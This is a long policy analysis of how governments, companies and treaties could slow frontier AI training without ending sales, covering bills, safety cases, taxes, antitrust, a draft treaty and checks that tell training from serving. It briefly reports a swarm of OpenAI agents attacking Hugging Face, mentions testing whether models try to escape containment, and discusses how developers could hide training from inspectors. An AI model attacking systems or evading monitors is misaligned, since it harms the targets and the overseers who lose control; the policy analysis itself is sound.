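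The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, comes closest to a training freeze. It would pause advanced AI development until the government set up an agency to protect the public from AI risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would also ban the release of "superintelligence", which it defines partly by the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without authorisation. Models already on sale can do some of this, so the Act's effect on them would depend on how many of the criteria a model had to meet.

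OpenAI also wants mandatory national requirements based on capability (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Capability is closer than compute to what the public cares about, but a developer can't measure it until the model has been at least partly trained. Compute is easier to estimate in advance. A law could therefore use planned compute to decide which runs need supervision, and capability tests during the run to decide whether training may continue.

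Congress had not passed any of these bills by the end of November 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the FRONTIER Act between its referral to two House committees on 23 July and early September. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills approved in committee had reached a full House vote. Bills that don't pass by early January will lapse with the current Congress.

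Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only weaker state laws and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The law would then come closer to regulating the internal research loop, but audits would not stop that loop. President Trump, who has dismissed calls to slow AI down, could veto the bill.

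### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power use similar documents.

A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that people can check. To show that an RL run is safe, a developer might claim that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors would notice an attempt, and that staff could stop the run in time. To support the first claim, the developer could let earlier versions of the model try to escape and report the results. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists other measures in the proposal, such as activity logs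 that nobody can alter and an alarm that automatically pauses the run.

By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the new requirements slow down releases. But OpenAI conducts these reviews itself, overseen by a committee of its nonprofit foundation's board. thezvi judged in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the plan would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out, though perhaps still not enough.

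A law could turn the safety case into a licence by requiring a regulator's approval before a training run could continue. Existing products could stay on sale because OpenAI's guidelines cover only RL training, not pre-training or the use of finished models. A company that proved its containment was excellent could therefore train a model of any capability. The licence would delay development by the time needed to prepare and review each case. To limit development further, the regulator would also have to consider what the finished model could do, including how much it would speed up the next round of research.

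### Keeping customers' money out of training

A government could try to weaken the revenue channel by forbidding companies to spend customers' money on training. Suppose a company receives $50 from customers and $50 from investors, and plans to spend $40 on serving and $60 on training. Under the ban, it can spend only the investors' $50 on training, so training spending falls by $10. If investors put in another $10, the ban has no effect on training.

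Anthropic could get around such a ban for years with money from investors. If research still took about two thirds of its compute in the third quarter of 2026, that research cost roughly $26 billion a year. The $117.6 billion it raised in November could cover more than four years at that rate, or less if costs kept rising. But investors supplied that money because they expected future sales. A law that reduced the profits they could expect from new models would reduce both investment and revenue.

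### Separating the company that serves from the one that trains

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman propose regulating AI with rules that governments developed for industries such as railways and telephone networks. One of these is structural separation, which bars a company from owning businesses at two levels of an industry, such as cloud computing and AI models. They want to stop dominant companies from using one business to favour another. To weaken the revenue loop, a government would instead have to separate serving finished models from training new ones.

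Separating training from serving would not by itself stop sales from funding training. At first-half ratios, Anthropic keeps about $66 of every $100 in sales after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. If the government split it into a training company and a serving company, the serving company would need models to sell and would pay the training company for them. A licence fee of $60 per $100 of sales would leave research with almost as much money as before. The training company could earn money only by producing models good enough to license, so it might train even more eagerly. To cut its income, the government would have to cap the licence fee too.

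The division would still prevent the training company from moving chips freely between customers and research, and require it to negotiate for usage data. Xu and colleagues study the opposite change, a merger between a developer and the company that builds products on its model. In their model, a merger raises efficiency when past use makes later adaptation much cheaper, and reduces investment when this effect is weak. Separation could therefore either raise or lower investment. But their result concerns companies that adapt models for particular products, so it may not apply to frontier training.

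AT&T is a useful precedent because it combined a profitable telephone service with a leading research laboratory, Bell Labs. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) describes how a 1956 antitrust settlement barred AT&T from industries outside telecommunications and made it license more than 7,800 patents for free. Under the settlement, AT&T could still fund Bell Labs with telephone revenue.

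### Regulating prices

A government could also regulate AI prices as it regulates those of electricity or water companies. Under the usual method, a regulator sets prices so that

allowed revenue = running costs + allowed rate of return × capital invested.

The effect on training depends on which costs the regulator accepts. Suppose it accepts only the cost of serving customers plus 10%. At Anthropic's first-half ratios (0.81 of revenue left after partner fees and marketing, 0.15 spent on serving), the regulated price p, as a fraction of the old one, would satisfy

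0.81p = 0.15 × 1.1,

so p would be about 0.20. Prices would fall by 80%. With the same amount of use at the third-quarter rate, the company would have about $1 billion a year left before salaries, compared with $45 billion at present prices. Even if it moved all its research chips to customers and sold 3.7 times as much, it would have less than $4 billion. Price regulation could therefore almost close the revenue channel, although a company with Anthropic's compute contracts would soon need new investors or a rescue.

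If the regulator instead counted training as a legitimate cost, customers would have to pay for it, and the company might even train more. If the company can borrow at 7% and the regulator allows a 10% return, each additional $10 billion of chips adds $300 million a year to its profit. Economists call this incentive to buy too much equipment the Averch–Johnson effect.

Price rules that covered only existing models would also encourage training, because a new model would escape the low price and so be worth more to the company relative to the one already on sale. To slow development, a price rule would have to cover future models too, and investors would have to believe it would last.

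### Taxing training compute

A tax on training compute takes the same share of a training budget whether the money comes from investors or customers. At a tax rate of t, a budget of M buys M/(1 + t) worth of compute, so a 50% tax would cut the training a fixed budget could buy by one third.

Anthropic could afford such a tax for some time. The tax on $26 billion of research compute would be $13 billion a year, about one ninth of what the company raised in November. The effect would also be small compared with the recent growth in spending, since a company that quadruples its compute spending every year makes up for a cut of one third in about three and a half months. The tax would slow training for longer once the company ran short of money.

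The tax could also move scarce chips from research to serving customers. Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, and an hour of use is worth $5 in research and $4 in serving customers. Without a tax, the company gains $2 an hour from research and $1 from serving customers, so it chooses research. A 50% tax raises the cost of research to $4.50, which cuts the gain to 50 cents, so the company uses the chip to serve customers instead. The tax would have little effect on companies that value research far above current sales, as Anthropic seems to.

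A tax on training compute would be hard to define. During reinforcement learning (RL), much of the computing time goes to generating attempts, which is the same kind of computation as answering customers. If the tax covered only the steps that change the weights, it would miss most of the cost of many RL runs. Companies would also have a reason to find algorithms that need less training compute, which would reduce both their tax bills and the tax's effect on progress.

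Taxes on AI can have aims other than slowing it. Crowell & Moring describe a plan by Senator Mark Warner to use revenue connected with the depreciation of AI data centres to retrain workers. A government that depended on such income might be reluctant to see AI training decline.

### Profit caps and the Windfall Clause

A profit cap limits owners' earnings but can encourage research, because research spending reduces profit. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would have about $34 billion a year left before paying for research compute. If the government took all profit above $5 billion, Anthropic could spend $29 billion on research compute and owe nothing under the cap. Shareholders might prefer this, because the research could raise the value of their shares.

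A profit cap does more to limit investment. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with any further profit going to its nonprofit parent. The company dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had disclosed that its planned investment of up to $40 billion could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure in time. A profit cap would therefore slow a company that relied on investors more than it would slow one that could pay for research from sales.

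The Windfall Clause, a milder idea that O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a voluntary but binding promise by AI companies to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In one illustrative version, a company would owe nothing until its annual profit exceeded 0.1% of the world's economic output, a threshold now above $100 billion. It would then give away 1% of profit above that threshold, with higher rates on still larger profits. A company earning $200 billion a year would give away less than $1 billion, so the clause would have almost no effect on research budgets now.

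Gifts of shares have little effect on research budgets either. thezvi reports that Amodei, in his reply to Calvin, cited Anthropic's contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. That contribution reduces the other shareholders' stakes but takes no cash out of research.

### Innovation, small firms and foreign rivals

Limits on training would delay any benefits stronger models might bring, such as medical and scientific discoveries. Corrigan argues more generally that competition pushes developers to improve their products, and that a few companies all building similar models could miss better approaches. Supporters of limits can reply that a training freeze would still allow better interfaces, specialised products and cheaper serving. These improvements would replace some of the lost progress, but not discoveries that need a more capable model.

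Limits on a dominant company can also help others to innovate. Economists whom Corrigan cites found that AT&T's 1956 settlement increased follow-on innovation outside telecommunications by 15%, much of it from small and medium-sized companies. But those companies benefited because they could use AT&T's inventions. If a government similarly made AI developers publish their weights, it would help rivals catch up, which could defeat the purpose of a slowdown. In Xu and colleagues' model, forced openness can also lead the developer to charge a high licence fee, so companies building on its model invest less in adapting it.

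Small firms would find licences and safety cases harder to afford than large companies would. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors respond by reserving most duties for developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin says the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, not on start-ups. This is a good answer to concerns about paperwork, but a freeze at the frontier would affect small developers differently, giving them time to catch up with the leaders but preventing them from overtaking. Subsidies might not help small firms either, since Xu and colleagues find that a developer can capture a subsidy for the companies using its model by raising its fee or making the model less open.

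Foreign rivals are a harder problem because a country can't directly stop training abroad. It can require foreign companies to follow the same rules as domestic ones if they want to sell models there, as the EU does with its AI Act. That protects domestic companies from unregulated competitors at home, but those competitors could still train and sell elsewhere. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed ones. If an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act stopped the leading developer for 135 days, a rival could catch up.

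The United States can also slow foreign developers by limiting their access to chips. Amodei supports export controls partly because he thinks they would let democracies negotiate AI safety agreements from a stronger position. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties wanted to use the year-end defence bill to tighten the controls, and that one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

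The existing controls had serious gaps. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Until a new rule in November, Chinese developers could also rent computing power on restricted chips in other countries. Better controls would give the United States more time to limit its own training without losing its lead, but they would not stop developers from using the chips they already had.

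## Could companies or countries agree to slow development without ending sales?

Most proposals for slowing AI development would leave today's products on sale. But by the end of November 2026, neither the leading companies nor their governments had agreed to limit training. The companies had promised audits, and the United States and China had promised to warn each other about accidents.

### Why a promise has to be conditional

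Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow their training, and both keep selling models either way. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B slows down | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A carries on | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B both do better if both slow down than if both carry on, because they gain time to make their models safe. But if B slows down, A can get 4 instead of 3 by carrying on and winning B's customers with a newer model. If B carries on, A gets 1 by carrying on too and 0 by slowing down. A therefore carries on whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so each ends up with 1 instead of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI laboratories.

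A conditional promise ("we stop if you stop, and we restart if you restart") changes the choice. If each developer could see immediately what the other was doing, A could never get 4 for long, so it would really be choosing between 3 and 1. In practice, cheating takes time to discover. Suppose the agreement covers T generations of models and B needs L generations to notice that A has cheated. Cheating pays A if

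4L + (T − L) > 3T, which means L > 2T/3.

A would have to hide its training for more than four generations of a six-generation agreement to gain from cheating. That threshold depends heavily on the payoff. If secret training were worth 10 per generation instead of 4, perhaps because it gave A a decisive lead, A would gain from cheating whenever L exceeded 2T/9, and hiding two of the six generations would be enough.

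A developer might also prefer slowing down together to winning alone. If the 4s in the table become 2s, each developer does best by slowing down if the other does, so neither has a reason to cheat. Each still needs to believe that the other will slow down, since slowing down alone still yields 0. AI executives' public statements fit this version better. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a post by a supporter of slower development, is more pessimistic. It argues that the two leading companies are driven by market competition and the need to justify their valuations.

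Anthropic has held back products on its own. According to a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that thezvi reprints, the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners until June, while it built safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. It delayed sales but not training. As thezvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators in even if other companies don't, but thinks the rest of a slowdown would do no good unless the whole industry takes part. Amodei thinks a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

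### What AI companies asked for in 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

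The signatories urged the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter set no limits on OpenAI or Anthropic, which made it easy for both companies to endorse.

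Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September. He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI was speeding up its own development and because a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage. Even "an extra year or two", he thought, could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He did not want to halt training. He proposed three steps:

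1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuous access, like that of employees, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek a similar agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would limit new products but not development, the opposite of a training freeze. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry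 Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but President Trump refused to slow down, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company can report a broken promise but cannot punish it. Evaluators who see enough could still make a conditional promise more credible by exposing cheating sooner. thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets.

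Amodei called for legal speed limits in November but still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also thinks AI's benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound everyone. If so, the main obstacle is getting others to join, and a conditional agreement could help. If not, Anthropic would oppose a full pause even if every rival accepted it.

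### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four requirements. Each company must control and monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent evaluator to assess them, and appoint a committee of independent directors to oversee everything. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that the government might later turn the commitments into law.

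None of the four requirements limits how fast or how much a company trains. A developer could double its training budget and still comply fully if its controls worked. Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The accord is voluntary, but the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the FTC could punish a company for breaking a public promise. The FTC could one day use the same power to enforce a promise about training, if companies made one. Rivals could also negotiate such a promise at the regular meetings, though competition law limits what they may agree to there.

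### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel is meant to stop an accident or misunderstanding from becoming a security crisis. By mid-November it was not yet working, and the two sides relied on direct contact between senior officials (VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026)). American officials planned to use the next summit to discuss how the two countries could warn each other about safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems.

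Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but does not specify them. Xi wanted the countries to coordinate so that AI always stays under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). But Trump said the same day that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

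The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough at the meeting between the United States and China. The two countries are therefore still far from agreeing to limit AI training, though a working channel for reporting accidents could give them practice in exchanging sensitive information. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. Such controls give China a reason to suspect that an agreed slowdown would serve American interests.

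### When slowing down together is illegal

An agreement between rival companies to develop AI more slowly looks much like an agreement not to compete, which competition law exists to prevent. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts use two tests. They treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or to restrict output for no purpose except to limit competition, as illegal "per se", which means a good motive is no defence. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

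Whether such an agreement between AI companies is legal could depend on how they frame it. Holland & Knight contrasts a joint promise to slow capability development with a joint promise to fund safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally than the first, but it would not necessarily slow any company down.

An agreement between AI companies to slow development could break antitrust law. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled by promising to stop. AI companies could argue that they were slowing a possible danger rather than a remedy, but that would help only if a court agreed to consider the difference. European law is no more permissive. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty lists limiting "technical development" as an example of what agreements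 may not do, though it exempts agreements that promote progress and share the benefits with consumers.

Even a public offer carries some risk, because the FTC has treated an invitation to collude as unfair competition although no rival accepted it. A company might therefore want legal advice before announcing "we will stop if our rivals stop."

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, an American law, requires courts to judge joint research projects under antitrust law's rule of reason and can reduce the damages companies would have to pay. Holland & Knight consider this only partial protection. For a real slowdown, Congress would probably have to exempt specific agreements on training from antitrust law, with a public text, approval by a government official and an expiry date. The exemption should not cover agreements on prices or customers, because a freeze would give the companies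 negotiating it a strong reason to discuss both.

A government can avoid the competition-law problem by ordering each company to slow down, because a company that obeys a law has made no agreement with its rivals. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers to stop when tests find dangerous capabilities, compares four arrangements. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with each other to pause, let a shared auditor test all their models and pause if any model fails, or follow a legal requirement. The second and third raise the hardest competition questions. The fourth needs new legislation in most countries, or at least a broad reading of existing powers. AI Futures Project, a research group, claims that the US government could already require companies to pace development, but a reader replied that no law allows it.

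### A treaty that would cap training

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence for now, published a detailed draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and a new international agency would check compliance. The agreement would treat the main activities as follows.

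| Activity | Rule | Effect on products |
|---|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ operations | Ban, with possible exceptions for safe fields such as medicine | No new general model of today's size |
| Post-training above 10²³ operations | Ban | Existing models get only small updates |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Report to the agency, which monitors the run | Specialised models remain possible |
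| Training below 10²² operations | No approval needed | Small models and adjustments continue |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Registration and monitoring at a declared site | Companies serve customers from monitored data centres |
| Running existing models | Allowed in general | Ordinary AI services stay available |
| Research on more capable or efficient AI, or on ways around the checks | Ban on the dangerous kinds | Fewer improvements from better methods |

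The cap of 10²⁴ operations is one tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and one hundredth of California's. It applies to new training, so a company could keep selling a model already trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The company could also fine-tune that model for law firms with 2 × 10²² operations, although it would have to report the run. A reinforcement learning run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be 500 times the post-training limit. Training a smaller copy with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would also be illegal, so customers would keep the service, but the company would lose one way to make it cheaper.

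The chip rule supports the training rule. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. Sixteen of them would need

10²⁴ / (16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years, to reach the cap. Small businesses and universities could therefore keep a few chips without registration, and the agency could concentrate on larger clusters.

### Limits on risk or on release dates

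In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project considers several ways to slow American companies and prefers a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would enforce. A company might, for example, have to keep the existential risk from its work below 1% a month. It could keep selling and improving a product whose risk was low. This limit is less strict than it sounds, because a risk of 1% a month would add up to 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, in a year. Nobody can yet measure such a risk to within a percentage point, and AI Futures Project accepts that the system would need more preparation and might be difficult to run well.

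*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a much simpler rule: all participants release new frontier generations less often, and may speed up again if the other side breaks the agreement. Anyone can check compliance by looking at release dates. But because the rule covers only releases, it might mainly delay sales rather than slow development. The proposal allows for a stronger version in which developers also report large training runs to governments. That would bring it closer to MIRI's draft, which is harder to check but limits development directly.

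### What nuclear test bans suggest

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear test explosions but does not require states to give up their weapons. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, and its laboratories maintain the existing warheads by replacing ageing parts, running computer simulations and doing experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. A training freeze would similarly allow companies to run and repair existing models but not to do large training runs.

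Two earlier treaties show what can go wrong with narrower limits. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but continued them underground. A rule that covered only the release of AI models could likewise drive development out of public view. In 1974 the Americans and Soviets limited underground tests to 150 kilotons of explosive power. Weapon designers kept improving warheads below that limit, much as AI developers could use better algorithms to improve models below a compute threshold. The 1974 treaty took 16 years to enter into force, partly because the two sides disagreed about how to verify compliance.

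The comparison with a nuclear test ban fails in several ways. Distant seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion, but a training run happens inside a data centre that may look the same when it is serving customers. Unlike warheads, AI models help to design their successors. They also earn revenue, which a company could save during a freeze and spend on training as soon as it ended. And better tools can make an AI service more capable without a training run.

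The test ban also shows that states may follow a norm that does not fully bind them. The 1996 treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Even so, in the 25 years after it opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out nuclear tests that other countries confirmed. AI companies might not show the same restraint. Most nuclear powers had already tested their weapons many times, and they expected to gain less from another test than a developer expects to gain from a better model.

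### Cheating, secret projects and better algorithms

A country might sign an agreement and still train models in secret. With 1,600 hidden H100s, it could reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations in about 18 days, so breaking the rule would be easy for anyone who could hide that many chips. Overtaking the models already on sale would be much harder, because the same chips would need about ten years to match a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, assuming the same training methods.

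However, the cheater could start from an existing model if it had the weights. A reinforcement learning run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would take the same chips about two and a half years, and a larger cluster would need proportionally less time. Keeping existing models in service therefore makes a freeze easier to accept but leaves anyone who breaks it a model to build on, especially when companies have published the weights. Supporters would answer that a large project also needs electricity, specialists and a supply of chips, all of which can reveal it. MIRI's draft adds inspections, whistleblower protections and, in extreme cases, coercive measures against a state that threatens to build superintelligence. The threat of force might deter cheating but could also keep countries from signing.

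MIRI's cap would also weaken as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by half every year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could match today's model of 2 × 10²⁶ after about seven and a half years. If it fell by two thirds every year, this would take less than five. The agency could lower the threshold over time, but a very low one would restrict ordinary research and require inspectors to monitor far more computers. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research. That closes part of the gap, but governments would find it much harder to decide which ideas scientists may pursue than to count large data centres.

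A temporary freeze on large training runs could end in a sudden jump if research and chips were not limited too. *We're Not Ready* warns that progress after such a ban could be much faster than if there had been no ban. Suppose that in each year of a three-year freeze, algorithms became three times as efficient and the supply of computing power doubled. Developers could then train with 27 × 8, or 216, times as much effective compute as before the freeze. Governments could lift the limit in steps, but each country would want assurance that the others were not skipping steps.

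### Who would gain from a slowdown

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect Anthropic and other large companies from new rivals. It also questions the evaluators' independence, noting that Anthropic will pay one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Governments could exempt small developers, as the FRONTIER Act largely would, and pay the evaluators from a common fund.

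The difficulty is greater with a low cap on training. Under MIRI's draft, a company that already had a large model could keep selling it, but a new company could not train an equal one. The treaty itself would protect the incumbents from new competitors, even if they formed no cartel. A higher cap would let other companies catch up, but it would permit more development and make a secret project harder to distinguish from a legal one. Governments could instead require the incumbents to license their models on fair terms, so that more companies could sell access without training new models.

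Open-weight models would preserve some competition too. Countries without leading developers would still depend on those that have them. Under a treaty led by the United States and China, these countries would have to give up building their own frontier models, so they would probably want guaranteed access to existing services and a say in when the limits end.

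## Can inspectors tell serving a model from training one?

Inspectors can usually tell ordinary training from ordinary serving, because the two differ in network traffic and power draw. Their job is harder when the operator hides the training or uses reinforcement learning (RL), which consists largely of the same work as serving. So far researchers have tested the checks on single chips, small groups of chips and simulated data centres, but not on a company that was trying to cheat.

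A training freeze needs checks that can distinguish serving from training because the same chips can be used for both. A company could switch its research chips to serving customers when the freeze began, then quietly return them to training a month later.

### How the two kinds of work differ

| | Training | Serving |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic between copies of the model | Heavy, at every step | Very little |
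| Memory | Weights, the proposed changes to them, and a record of recent changes | Weights and stored calculations for current conversations |
| Power | Rises and falls in a regular rhythm | Varies with customers' requests |
| What leaves the building | Little until the finished weights, often hundreds of gigabytes | A steady stream of answers |

The traffic differs because a large training run uses many copies of the model at once. Each copy works on different data, and after every step the copies must combine the weight changes they have computed. Copies that serve customers don't need to communicate with each other.

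Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the proposed changes fill about 1.34 terabytes (1.34 × 10¹² bytes). A group of chips holding one copy sends and receives this amount at each step. If a step takes ten seconds, the traffic is

2 × 1.34 × 10¹² / 10 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes a second.

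A group of 72 chips serving the same model might produce 10,000 tokens a second per chip. At two bytes per token, the whole group would produce 1.4 million bytes a second, nearly 200,000 times less.

The power rhythm has the same cause. Chips draw more power while they compute and less while they exchange results, and in a large training run this cycle repeats about once a second. A sensor close to a chip can also detect the brief dip in power when the algorithm updates the weights.

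Traffic inside a single server is a poor guide to whether it is training or serving a model, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), because both tasks split a model across neighbouring chips. The number of chips assigned to a job is also a poor guide when the operator decides how to divide the work.

### Why reinforcement learning looks like serving

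A model does the same calculation when it generates an attempt in RL as when it answers a customer. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) gives the standard estimate that a model with N weights needs 2N operations per token, roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Training on a token needs this calculation plus a second one, twice as large, to work out how to change each weight, for a total of about 6N operations.

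Suppose an RL run trains on one tenth of the tokens it generates. For each token generated, it spends 2N on generation and an average of 0.6N on training, so generation's share of the compute is

2 / (2 + 0.6) ≈ 77%.

In an RL run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, only about 1.2 × 10²⁵ would be training in the narrow sense. If the run trained on every token it generated, generation's share of the operations would fall to 25%.

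Generation takes a larger share of the time than of the operations, because the chips spend much of generation waiting for data from memory. *RollPacker* (2025) timed one task and found that generation took 71% of the time, scoring 7% and training 22%. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generation took 84% of the time for a programming model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. With shorter answers, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) found shares of 49% and 58%.

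*ReFlow* (2026) describes an increasingly common setup for reinforcement learning (RL), in which one set of machines generates attempts at problems while another updates the weights. An inspector who looked only at the first set would see a model answering questions. But the second set has to keep sending new weights to the first. For a model as large as DeepSeek-R1, sending one full update at a million bytes a second would take more than 15 days. A limit on network traffic could therefore slow RL even though most of its computation looks like serving.

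Some work that helps build the next model involves no training. When a model writes synthetic data or does research for its developer, the chips are only serving the model. Even a perfect training detector would miss the thousands of agents that do research and engineering inside Anthropic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. If a government also wanted to limit internal research by AI, inspectors would have to find out who was using the model and why.

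### The proposed checks

| Check | What it can establish | Cost to ordinary customers | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns the chips and where they are | None | Feasible for new chips, incomplete for existing ones |
| Limit on traffic between groups of chips | That the groups are not training a large model together at normal speed | Little for text, possible delays for images and new models | Small prototype |
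| Classification from built-in sensors | Whether a chip is training, if the readings are genuine | None | Usable by cloud companies |
| Classification from outside power sensors | The same, without trusting the operator's software | None | Tested on single chips and in simulations |
| Re-running logged answers | That the declared model produced them | The provider must keep records of conversations | Software exists for openly available models |
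| Secure reporting by the chips themselves | What each chip has done | Little or none | Early design |
| Inspectors and whistleblowers | What the work is for, and whether equipment is missing from the records | None | Needs a trained staff and legal protection |

### Finding the chips and limiting their traffic

A company can't prove that it has stopped training if inspectors don't know about all its chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares the checks in eight proposals for international agreements, reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, but has located only 15% in particular data centres. Epoch AI's search covered only large sites and used public sources, so inspectors with legal powers should find more.

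Inspectors could register new chips more easily than they could find those already in use, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all new chips and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A secret site large enough to exceed the training cap in MIRI's draft treaty within weeks might therefore escape notice. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden sites to become the weakest point of any agreement as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

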